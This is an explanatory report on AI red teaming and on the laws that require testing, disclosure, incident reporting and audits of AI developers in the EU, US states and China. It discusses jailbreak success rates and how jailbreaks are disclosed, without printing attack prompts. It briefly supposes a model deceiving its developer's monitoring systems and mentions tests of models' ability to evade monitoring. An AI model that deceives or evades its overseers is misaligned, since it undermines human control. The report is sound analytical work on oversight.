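Individual results differ more than the averages do. On one heavily guarded model, general requests for physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time, and more specific ones about 5%. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions worked best. Changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as switching target models (1.31).

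The results for examples and definitions are weaker than the number of attacks suggests. Feffer and colleagues used the five original documents with these features already present or absent, rather than adding or removing them, so some other difference between the documents may explain the results. The experiment also involved no human testers, who might respond to instructions differently. The main patterns did recur when the researchers used a more powerful model as the attacker.

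If a red team reports few harms of some kind, its instructions may be the reason. Feffer and colleagues want red teams to publish those instructions, or at least describe them when the exact text could help attackers.

### Who decides what succeeded

A red team also needs a rule for what counts as success, and researchers often borrow one without examining it. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Only five developed their own definition of harmfulness, and 23 gave no definition. Most of the others used a definition from earlier work or let an automated evaluator decide what was harmful.

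To test how much the choice of evaluator matters, Wan and colleagues used one attack on two older Llama models from Meta and gave the same 1,040 responses to eight evaluators. The attack's measured success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the evaluator and the model. A researcher who labelled the responses by hand found rates of 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Yet one evaluator rated Llama 2 as the weaker model, by 4.4% to 1.9%, and another rated Llama 3 as weaker, by 7.7% to 3.5%, so a company could advertise whichever result favoured its product.

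Some of the disagreements were about what counts as harm. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates, which two evaluators flagged as violent and two others treated as parody. Other disagreements came from simple errors, as when an evaluator flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. The results also depended on the cutoff score. One AI judge scored responses from 1 to 5, and the success rate based on its scores was 4.6% when the researchers counted scores of 3 or higher, but 1.3% when they counted only 5s.

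Still, all eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses. When Wan and colleagues compared the attack with a much stronger one, every evaluator ranked the stronger attack far higher. Large differences in success rates may therefore hold even with a poorly chosen evaluator, while differences of a few percentage points may not. The hand labels came from one person and are open to dispute.

### Is red teaming theatre?

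*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* warned of "security theater" in 2024. The strongest reply is that some systems have become much harder to attack. AISI links the rise in attack time from 10 minutes to seven hours to extra layers of safeguards and to companies' greater efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks. Testing done only for show would not have achieved this. Some testing has also become routine. OpenAI describes AISI's red teaming of its safeguards against biological misuse as an ongoing collaboration that is not tied to a particular launch.

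But red teaming still has no common structure. A 2026 study led by Feffer, who also led the 2024 review, found that red-teaming instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some organisations reported that they had done red teaming without describing the instructions at all, so readers cannot tell whether the attack was serious or token.

Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming began as a way to challenge plans and assumptions, and that AI companies have reduced it to attacking models they have already built. They would extend it across seven stages of a system's life, from inception to retirement. The early stages would raise questions that a team can't answer by looking for jailbreaks shortly before launch. At inception, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. During design, it would ask how people might come to rely on the product too much.

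Developers can reply that narrow tests are easier to interpret, because switching off the other protections shows how well the model resists by itself. Some tests now also cover more than the model's answers. OpenAI checked whether GPT-5.6 models working on a user's computer would overwrite the user's changes. In 2026, AISI reported early lessons from attacking the systems AI companies use internally to monitor their models.

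These replies work better for technical systems than for users. An attacker working for a few hours cannot learn what happens to a lonely person who talks to a chatbot every night for a year. AISI uses randomised trials to study emotional dependence, which seems a better approach than expanding red teaming to cover it. If the term came to include every critical question about a product, the public would learn even less than it does now from a company's statement that it had done red teaming.

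### After the discovery

OpenAI describes handling reported jailbreaks by reproducing the failure, mitigating it and testing again. These failures can be hard to reproduce because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, caution that a success rate from one session may not recur in another. The practitioners Park and colleagues interviewed wanted each attack recorded so that they could run it again after a repair.

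Rerunning an attack once is rarely enough to show that a repair worked. If the attack succeeded one time in ten before the repair, a single rerun would fail 90% of the time even if the repair had done nothing. The tester would need 29 failures in a row before the chance of seeing that result with an ineffective repair fell below 5%.

Repairs can also make a model less useful. The cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models, but they also obstruct some legitimate users. OpenAI lets these users retry their requests on less capable models. A retest should therefore include harmless requests as well as attacks. Developers who have released a model's weights cannot repair the copies that other people already hold.

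OpenAI also keeps old jailbreaks and used them to test a later model, GPT-6 Astra. On a set of jailbreaks for cyber misuse, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Reusing saved attacks in this way turns a red team's discoveries into a benchmark. A high score is good evidence that the model resists those attacks but weaker evidence that it resists new ones, so OpenAI also ran new rounds of automated red teaming.

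Outsiders who find a flaw also have to decide when to make it public. Software-security researchers commonly tell the vendor privately, allow time for a fix and then publish. In September 2025 AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre explored how far this approach could work for AI safeguards. It does not fully suit AI, because a developer may block one version of a jailbreak and leave close variants working, and the same jailbreak may defeat other companies' models. Publishing the jailbreak would warn those companies but also inform attackers. Feffer and colleagues published their overall findings and withheld the raw attacks, but offered them on request to researchers and the affected developers' safety teams.

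Outside testers also need permission to look for flaws. Feffer and colleagues asked several companies for permission to test their closed models, received no reply and did not test them. They could test only the five open models and one proprietary family to which they had authorised access. A company that doesn't answer can therefore avoid scrutiny from careful researchers, but criminals still look for flaws without permission.

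The safe harbors that speakers requested at Princeton's 2024 workshop would address this. A company would promise not to sue or ban testers who follow set rules, such as reporting flaws privately and leaving other people's data alone. Companies have some reason to hesitate, because a researcher's prompts can look exactly like an attacker's and a criminal could claim to be doing research. Registering testers would help separate researchers from attackers, but it would also let the company choose who examines it. Bounty programmes, which reward outsiders for finding ways round a safeguard, give the company similar control over the rules. A company can waive only its own claims, so legislators would need to protect testers whose work might break the criminal law.

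### The profile of red teaming

Red teaming can uncover harms that no standard mentions, in any part of a system that the testers can reach. It is less suited to harms that appear only across many cases. For example, if a hiring tool ranks women slightly lower than equally qualified men, each ranking may look acceptable on its own, and someone has to compare many decisions to detect the bias.

A successful attack is strong evidence because others can examine the record and try to repeat it. The strength of the evidence from an unsuccessful search depends on the testers' skill, instructions, access and time. That evidence can also become outdated even if the product does not change, since attackers may acquire better tools.

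Red teams cannot order developers to fix the problems they find. In-house testers have to persuade their managers, and outside testers can publish their findings if their contracts allow it. A law that requires adversarial testing still leaves the developer to decide whether to fix the problems, unless it also requires the developer to act on the results.

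## What the law requires of developers and deployers

Laws require AI companies to test their systems, but they also limit what the companies may do and require them to disclose information, report incidents or obtain permission before they act. These five kinds of duty produce different evidence.

Some laws limit conduct, either by forbidding something, such as offering an app that undresses people in photographs, or by requiring a precaution, such as a human check on automated decisions. These limits don't generate evidence of compliance, so somebody has to complain or investigate to find out whether a company has complied. Laws that require testing produce results, but the results are only as good as the testing method. Disclosure requirements produce documents that outsiders can compare with a company's conduct, but even a thorough safety plan does not show that the system is safe.

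Incident reports come from real use, so they can reveal failures that no tester thought of. A lack of reports is hard to interpret, because the product may be safe or the company may not be looking for failures. A duty to obtain permission produces an application and an official decision before the product reaches the public. When evidence is scarce, the company has to wait until it can prove that the product is safe, whereas the product would stay on sale if a regulator had to prove that it was dangerous.

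### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act contains all five kinds of duty, though it rarely requires permission. One exception is live facial recognition by police, which normally needs advance approval from a court or an independent authority. The law bans nine practices, according to the European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*. These include social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools and, from December 2026, AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The Act classes other uses as high-risk, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan.

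Most of the duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name. A company that sells a tool for ranking job applicants, for example, must manage the tool's risks throughout its life, check the training data for bias, write technical documentation and make the tool keep logs automatically. The tool must be accurate and secure enough for its purpose, and staff at the employer using it must be able to oversee and overrule it. After the sale, the company must monitor how the tool performs and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days.

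As a deployer, the employer has lighter duties. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool and keep the logs for at least six months. Before first using a high-risk system, public bodies and some lenders and insurers must also assess its effects on people's fundamental rights.

Before selling the tool, the provider must carry out a "conformity assessment" to show that the tool meets the requirements. Article 43 of the Act lets providers do this themselves for most of the listed uses, including hiring, education and credit. The provider checks its own quality-management system and technical documentation, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity. No outsider needs to examine the tool, so this is first-party checking in ISO/IEC's terms.

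The rules are stricter for biometric systems, such as face recognition. Providers may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied official standards or specifications that cover the requirements. Otherwise they must use a "notified body", an outside organisation that a government has approved to do the assessments. AI in medical devices and other regulated products goes through the existing procedure for that product, which often also involves a notified body.

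A substantially modified system needs a new assessment, which partly addresses configuration drift. But a provider that assesses itself also makes the first judgement about whether a change is substantial. It may also decide that its system is not high-risk if the system only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human decision, and does not profile people. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites legal scholars who criticise this self-assessed exemption.

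The EU AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply to listed uses such as hiring from August 2026, and to AI built into regulated products from August 2027. The AI Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments, postponed these dates to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Until December 2027, the Act's bans and older laws on discrimination and data protect job applicants in the EU, but the high-risk rules do not.

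### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

General-purpose AI models have separate rules, which the Commission's AI Office began to enforce in August 2026. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, though open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). A provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can add models below the threshold.

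Under Article 55, providers of these models must do four things:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks
- assess and mitigate systemic risks across the EU
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack

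"Adversarial testing" here means red teaming. The article does not specify how long the testing should last, who should do it or what result would be acceptable. Still, its reference to the state of the art gives regulators grounds to reject a test in which two employees spend an afternoon trying prompts from a public list.

The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies have to show compliance another way.

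Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own testing. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process, or if the company searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

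Both exceptions are understandable, since repeating a full evaluation for every minor update would waste scarce expertise. But the developer decides whether a new model is similar enough to an old one, and an outsider might dispute that judgment. The other exception allows a release to go ahead on schedule with a weaker check when evaluators are in short supply.

The Code also requires signatories to give some outside evaluators free access to their models after release, including versions with the fewest safeguards. Signatories must not sue these evaluators over their findings if the evaluators follow certain rules. This is close to the safe harbor that researchers have sought, but it covers only evaluators the company has accepted.

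### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely mainly on disclosure. Both concentrate on catastrophic risk, such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They do not cover biased hiring tools. The two laws have nearly identical thresholds, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

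| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Frontier model | Over 10²⁶ operations in training | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Also has over $500 million in annual revenue | Same |
| Published safety framework | Large frontier developers | Same |
| Report when releasing a model | All frontier developers | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
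| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years |

A safety framework is a document in which the developer explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, decides whether its safeguards are adequate, secures unreleased weights and responds to incidents. Neither state sets the level of risk that a developer may accept. The developer sets that level itself, publishes it and must by law follow its own framework, so an auditor checks the developer against criteria the developer wrote. A company with a cautious framework can therefore break the law in more ways than one with a permissive framework, although a permissive framework may embarrass the company in public.

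The incident deadlines would matter most in a crisis that is still developing. Suppose a developer discovers on 1 March 2027 that one of its models has been deceiving the company's monitoring systems in a way that raises catastrophic risk. New York's law would require a report by 4 March and California's by 16 March. The shorter deadline lets officials warn others sooner, but the developer may not yet know what went wrong. Fifteen days allows time for a proper investigation, during which another company might run into the same problem without warning. A company subject to both laws will have to meet New York's deadline.

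### China's tests before release

Under China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI, a public service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities through a system run by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Since a company needs the regulator to accept its filing before launching, this works much like a licensing system.

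China's tests are also more specific than anything in Article 55 or SB 53. In 2024, the country's cybersecurity standards committee published technical requirements that list 31 kinds of risk, from discrimination and breaches of privacy to content that threatens state power. A company must maintain a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and its model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 or more. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer.

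These figures let officials compare results across companies, and the limit on refusals discourages developers from passing the tests with a model that refuses too often to be useful. But a model can pass even if it gives unacceptable answers to 100 of 1,000 questions. A fixed question bank is also a benchmark, so it is a poor measure of how a model holds up against attackers who adapt. One purpose of the tests is political censorship, so a pass partly measures obedience to the state.

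The Chinese and American rules cover different systems. A small company with a public chatbot may have to file in China but have no obligations under SB 53. The Chinese measures don't cover powerful models that developers use only internally, but California requires large frontier developers to send it regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

### A model below the threshold

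According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new performance records. The figure comes from Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN notes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the figure includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. This matters because SB 53 counts reinforcement learning and fine-tuning as well as the original training run.

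Two definitions determine which duties still apply to such a model. A "frontier model" is one whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes the law's definition of a "frontier developer" as a company that has "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model. Starting a single training run of that size therefore brings a company under the law, even if it has not finished the run or released the model, whereas high revenue alone does not.

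The duties mostly apply to frontier models. The bill's official digest, which the news organisation CalMatters reproduces, describes a framework that applies to the developer's frontier models, and the definition of catastrophic risk is also limited to them. The table shows how this wording applies to a model below the threshold from a developer with more than $500 million in revenue.

| Duty under SB 53 | If the developer has never started training a frontier model | If the developer has also trained a frontier model |
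|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No duty | Must have one, but it need not cover the smaller model |
| Publish a report at release | No duty | No duty for the smaller model |
| Report critical incidents | No duty | Only incidents that involve a frontier model |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No duty | Only for frontier models |
| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | No duty | Applies to frontier models and to the company's management of catastrophic risk |
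| Protect staff who report catastrophic dangers | No duty | Applies, but the dangers must involve a frontier model |

The word "most" in Kaplan's statement suggests that Anthropic has trained at least one model above the threshold, and a commenter replying to backslashN guesses that Mythos and Fable are above it. If it has, Anthropic is a large frontier developer and must have a framework. But it could release a record-setting model that used 9 × 10²⁵ operations without publishing the report that SB 53 requires for frontier models, though it may well publish one voluntarily. The result should be similar in New York from January 2027, because its definitions are materially the same.

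A model can also cross the threshold after release. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and later uses another 2 × 10²⁵ for further training, the total reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the updated version is a frontier model.

The EU threshold is ten times lower. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations uses nine times that amount, so Article 55 would apply unless the provider rebutted the presumption. The provider could therefore have to conduct adversarial testing in the EU without owing a safety report in California for the same release.

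### Why count computing power?

Computing power appeals to legislators as a regulatory threshold because a company can estimate it before training begins, without waiting for disputed test results. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argued that larger training runs had produced more capable models, and that more capable models pose greater risks because many of their capabilities can be misused. It also urged regulators to update the thresholds and combine them with other measures.

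The link between computing power and ability has since weakened. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that when the EU drafted its Act, pre-training (the initial stage, in which a model learns from a vast body of text) made up 90–99% of training compute. Much of a model's ability now comes from other methods, such as training it on data generated by another model, and regulators often don't count the compute these methods use. The preamble to the EU Act counts synthetic data generation, but SB 53 does not mention it.

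Anthropic's models show how much the later stages of training can add. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on its capabilities index. A regulator who looked only at pre-training would have seen almost no difference between them.

Fixed thresholds also cover more models as computing gets cheaper. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Many of these will be far from the frontier by then. A threshold can therefore burden companies whose models have become ordinary while missing an efficient new model that is more dangerous.

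Raising or lowering the number would fix only one of these problems. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a November 2026 proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist to set limits by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Kaplan points out that this measure does not reflect reinforcement learning at all. Anthropic would instead combine tests of finished models' capabilities, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI contributes to developing new systems. These tests are closer to what lawmakers care about, but companies would have more room to argue about the results.

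A simpler fix would be to keep the threshold for deciding which companies the law covers, but apply the release duties to all of those companies' most capable models. California could consider this when its Department of Technology recommends updates to the definitions, which SB 53 requires every year from January 2027.

### Ways round the EU Act

Companies can also arrange their business so that a law does not cover it. Yew and colleagues use the term "avoision" for conduct that obeys the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, for example, some seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar crops that did not count as genetically modified. Yew and colleagues estimate that complying with the AI Act costs up to €400,000 for some systems, which gives companies an incentive to avoid being covered by it.

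A company might try to avoid the Act's definition of an AI system, which covers machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy. It could have a person approve each output and argue that its software only gives advice. It could also pass the AI's output through a conventional rule-based program and market the whole product as ordinary software. Yew and colleagues observe that neither change necessarily reduces the risk, since people tend to rely too heavily on advice from AI. The argument about human approval also looks weak, because the Act lists CV-sorting software as high-risk and requires human oversight of it. That requirement would make little sense if involving a person took a system out of scope.

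A company may have a better chance of avoiding the Act if it keeps its system and the output outside the EU. The Act applies to a foreign company if people in the EU use its system's output. Suppose a company runs its model outside Europe and gives the output to an employee there, who then makes a decision about someone in France. The company could argue that only the employee's decision reached the EU. According to its preamble, the Act should cover output intended for use in the EU, to prevent circumvention, but it is less clear that this includes a human decision based on the output.

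The exemptions create more loopholes. The Act does not apply to systems developed solely for scientific research, and Yew and colleagues argue that this exemption does not clearly exclude commercial research. A company could develop a product under the exemption and then let the data or models be used in its commercial work. Open-source systems are also exempt unless they are high-risk or banned. Open-source general-purpose models are exempt from some duties unless they pose systemic risk.

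Finally, a company could choose a category with lighter duties. A firm that sells an exam-marking system is the provider of a high-risk system. If it instead sells a general-purpose model and lists education as one of many uses, it may have much less to do. The duties can then fall on a school, which can become the provider under Article 25 if it puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use. But the developer is better placed than the school to carry out the required risk management and documentation.

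Yew and colleagues, writing in 2025, had little evidence of companies doing these things under the Act and drew most of their examples from other laws. Like a red team's list of successful attacks, their catalogue shows where the law might fail but not how often.

### Two bills that go further

Two bills before the US Congress would rely less on companies' own judgement. Senator Adam Schiff introduced one of them, the MONITOR Act, on 3 December 2026. It would require developers to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Independent verification organisations would do the checking, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee the system.

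The SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the public, or even the companies' own staff, could use them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The government could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the current proposals but criticise its timetable. The power to issue emergency orders would arrive almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months.

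Both bills would give officials evidence that SB 53 does not. SB 53 gives them a developer's summary of its own assessments, while the SAFE AI Act would give them results from their own staff, who might notice a test the company had left out. But the government would need enough skilled people to do this work, and would have to compete for them with the companies it regulates.

### Disclosure or detailed rules?

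Supporters of disclosure argue that nobody yet knows enough to write good detailed rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) recommends starting with mandatory transparency, because AI develops too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. If a statute names particular tests or safeguards, companies may have to keep using them after better ones appear. Under a disclosure law, developers can change their methods as long as they explain them and do what they have promised. Regulators can compare the published frameworks to learn which practices to make mandatory.

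The compute threshold in SB 53 supports the argument about speed. California enacted the law in September 2025, and within about 14 months Anthropic had revealed that most of its new models were below the threshold. But disclosure laws have this problem too, because they need a rule about who must disclose, and that rule can also go out of date.

A more basic objection is that disclosure lets companies set their own standards. When she announced the SAFE AI Act, Representative Sara Jacobs complained that "the companies write their own rules" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A developer can publish a weak framework, follow it and release a dangerous model without breaking the law. Publication helps only if customers, journalists or legislators understand the document and can put pressure on the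 company. They may also see a redacted version, since companies can withhold trade secrets and security details.

Defenders of disclosure laws can argue that a published promise is easier to enforce than a private one, and that legislators can add stricter rules as they learn. This argument is persuasive when early mistakes are small enough to correct, but much less so for a model that could help someone release a pathogen, because people would already have died by the time the incident was reported. For harms of that kind, there is a stronger case for requiring developers to obtain permission, even though this would cause delays and officials might block a safe model.

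Detailed rules also work well when lawmakers can describe the harmful conduct exactly. The EU, for example, banned apps that undress people in photographs, because lawmakers don't need several years of published frameworks to decide whether companies should sell them.

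## Audits required by law

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks, but neither law requires an outsider to check that developers follow them. Other laws do require such checks. A company that commissions an audit voluntarily can choose the criterion and the auditor, keep the report private and ignore the result. New York City, the European Union and Illinois have taken these choices away from companies to different extents.

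| | New York City | European Union | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs an audit | Employers using automated hiring tools | Very large online platforms and search engines | Large frontier developers |
| First reports | 2023 | 2024 | 2028 or later |
| Criterion | None, only a prescribed calculation | Duties in the Digital Services Act | Duties in the state law, including following the developer's own framework |
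| Who gets the report | The public gets a summary | Regulators get all of it, and the public may get a redacted copy | The state and the public get a redacted copy |
| After a bad result | No further duty under this law | The platform must follow the auditor's recommendations or explain why not | The attorney general can sue over violations |

### New York City's impact ratios

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to commission yearly independent bias audits of the automated tools they use to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion. Employers must also post the results and tell candidates about the tool (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

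The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio. To calculate it, the auditor finds the share of each group that the tool selects, then divides each group's share by the highest share. If a tool picks 40 of 100 men and 24 of 80 women for interviews, the selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of sex and race. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

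Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer complies by commissioning the audit and posting the figures, whether the ratio is 0.75 or 0.25. US federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, under the four-fifths rule, but the law does not adopt that rule. Because an audit judges a system against a criterion and the law sets none, the city's "bias audit" is strictly a compulsory evaluation.

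One reason not to set a pass mark is that the ratio doesn't reflect sample size. In the example, even if the tool treated men and women identically, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in six. If the tool had picked 400 of 1,000 men and 240 of 800 women, the ratio would still be 0.75, but chance would be a very unlikely explanation. A pass mark of 0.8 would treat the two employers alike. Another reason is that the ratio doesn't show whether the men and women were equally qualified, so an employer with a poor ratio may have a good explanation, and one with a perfect ratio may still be rejecting stronger candidates from one group.

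Still, the figures are useful only if employers publish them, and few do. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for the required documents. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

The other 373 employers may have been complying with the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's rules define this phrase narrowly, so a tool can fall outside the law if some other factor counts for at least as much in the decision. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered and don't have to tell anyone what they conclude. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because outsiders cannot tell whether an employer without a report has no such tool, has an exempt one, or is breaking the law. An employer whose lawyers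 have seen a low ratio also has a reason to conclude that its tool is exempt.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, has struggled with the same problem. The New York State Comptroller audited its work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results that December. The department had checked 32 companies and found one potential violation. The Comptroller's staff found 17 at the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), though nobody has established how many were real. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the department's reviews and its handling of complaints. Complaints are an unreliable way to find violations of this law because applicants who never receive a notice may not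 know that a tool has screened them.

The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the city promised improvements. The New York City Council has since passed *Local Law No. 25* (2026), which orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. The study may produce better evidence about these tools, but it does not require employers to say whether they use them.

### The EU's audits of large platforms

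Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The AI systems these audits cover are mainly those that recommend posts and videos. Auditors check whether a platform has kept its commitments under codes of conduct and met its duties under the Act, which include assessing and reducing "systemic risks" such as harm to children.

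The auditor's overall opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is positive without comments, the auditor must recommend changes. The platform then has a month to explain how it will make them or why it won't. The platform may remove confidential material from the published report, but it must send the complete version to the regulators.

The first reports appeared in late 2024 and included negative overall opinions, so some auditors were willing to fail the companies that paid them. However, under the European Commission's rules, failing a single duty makes the overall opinion negative. A platform with an incomplete archive of advertisements can therefore get the same overall opinion as one that has ignored serious risks to children. Readers need the auditor's conclusions on the individual duties to tell them apart.

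Those conclusions are more informative when the duty is precise. An auditor can easily check whether users can appeal the removal of a post. The duty to reduce systemic risks is much harder to audit, because the measures must be "reasonable, proportionate and effective" and there is no agreed way to measure this for a risk like compulsive use by teenagers. The Commission's rules require platforms to tell auditors which benchmarks they use to monitor their own compliance. An auditor who relied heavily on these might confirm that a platform had followed a sensible procedure without learning whether teenagers were any safer.

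In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) expected traditional auditing firms to carry out many of the audits, and warned that standard procedures, subcontracting and tight timetables could displace the more ambitious methods that researchers had developed. They based this prediction on the law and the early industry, before the first audit reports appeared. It suggests that requiring audits by law does not necessarily create demand for good ones.

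### Illinois and the audit of frontier developers

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the third US state to regulate frontier developers, after California and New York. Its law, SB 315, goes further than theirs by requiring an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The requirement applies to large frontier developers, which Illinois defines the same way as the other two states. It takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

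Lawyers describe the audit's scope differently. The law firm Latham & Watkins writes that the auditor must assess whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the whole Act. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes an audit of compliance with only the section on safety frameworks. If the narrower reading is right, the auditor might not have to check whether the developer reported incidents within 72 hours or protected whistleblowers, because those duties are in other parts of the Act.

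The word "substantially" also leaves room for disagreement, because the auditor has to judge how much each failure matters. If a developer keeps 49 of the 50 commitments in its framework, most people would say it had substantially complied if the broken one was a promise to update a web page by a certain date. They might not if it was a promise to test whether a model could help with biological weapons before releasing it.

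The law makes that judgement easier to check by requiring the auditor's report to describe and explain every material deviation. A reader can then see what went wrong and disagree with the overall conclusion. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. It must state the auditor's methods, the kinds of information reviewed and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

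Auditors need "demonstrated competence", which includes experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of suitable firms at first, because financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety and safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other.

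According to the law firm Cooley, auditors must also follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. These can govern how an auditor collects and documents evidence, but they are less useful for judging whether a developer's test for dangerous biological knowledge was any good.

The developer must give the auditor all the materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. These materials should be enough to establish whether a promised meeting took place or whether an executive approved a release, but other claims need testing. If the developer promises in its framework that filters will block nearly all requests for help with a pathogen, the auditor can read the developer's test results, but can confirm them only by testing the filters. The auditor would have to persuade the developer that access to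 the model was reasonably necessary.

Developers can impose security measures, such as requiring auditors to work on the premises, keep what they see confidential, and not copy documents. These measures resemble the secure rooms that Casper and colleagues proposed, and they make it reasonable to expect developers to show auditors sensitive files. But the law also lets developers restrict note-taking. Auditors need a record of what they saw to defend disputed findings and compare evidence from year to year. Letting auditors take notes that stay in the building would protect the developer's secrets without making auditors rely on memory.

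Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify what it has removed, as far as it can without revealing the protected information. The state attorney general and the emergency management agency also receive a redacted copy. The developer must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, but DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to see it.

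A company that fails an audit initially decides how much of the failure the state can read about. A redacted paragraph headed "cybersecurity" might contain a detail that would help thieves, or a finding that the company protected its model weights poorly. The attorney general could presumably demand the full report in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to sue.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, those maximums equal 0.2% and 0.6% of revenue. The evidence an audit creates may have a greater effect than the penalties. Cooley warns clients that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and that the findings may be used in lawsuits. It suggests that companies review the role of legal privilege, the rule that keeps some communications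 with lawyers confidential. The risk that opponents could use the report in court also gives companies a good reason to correct faults before the auditor arrives.

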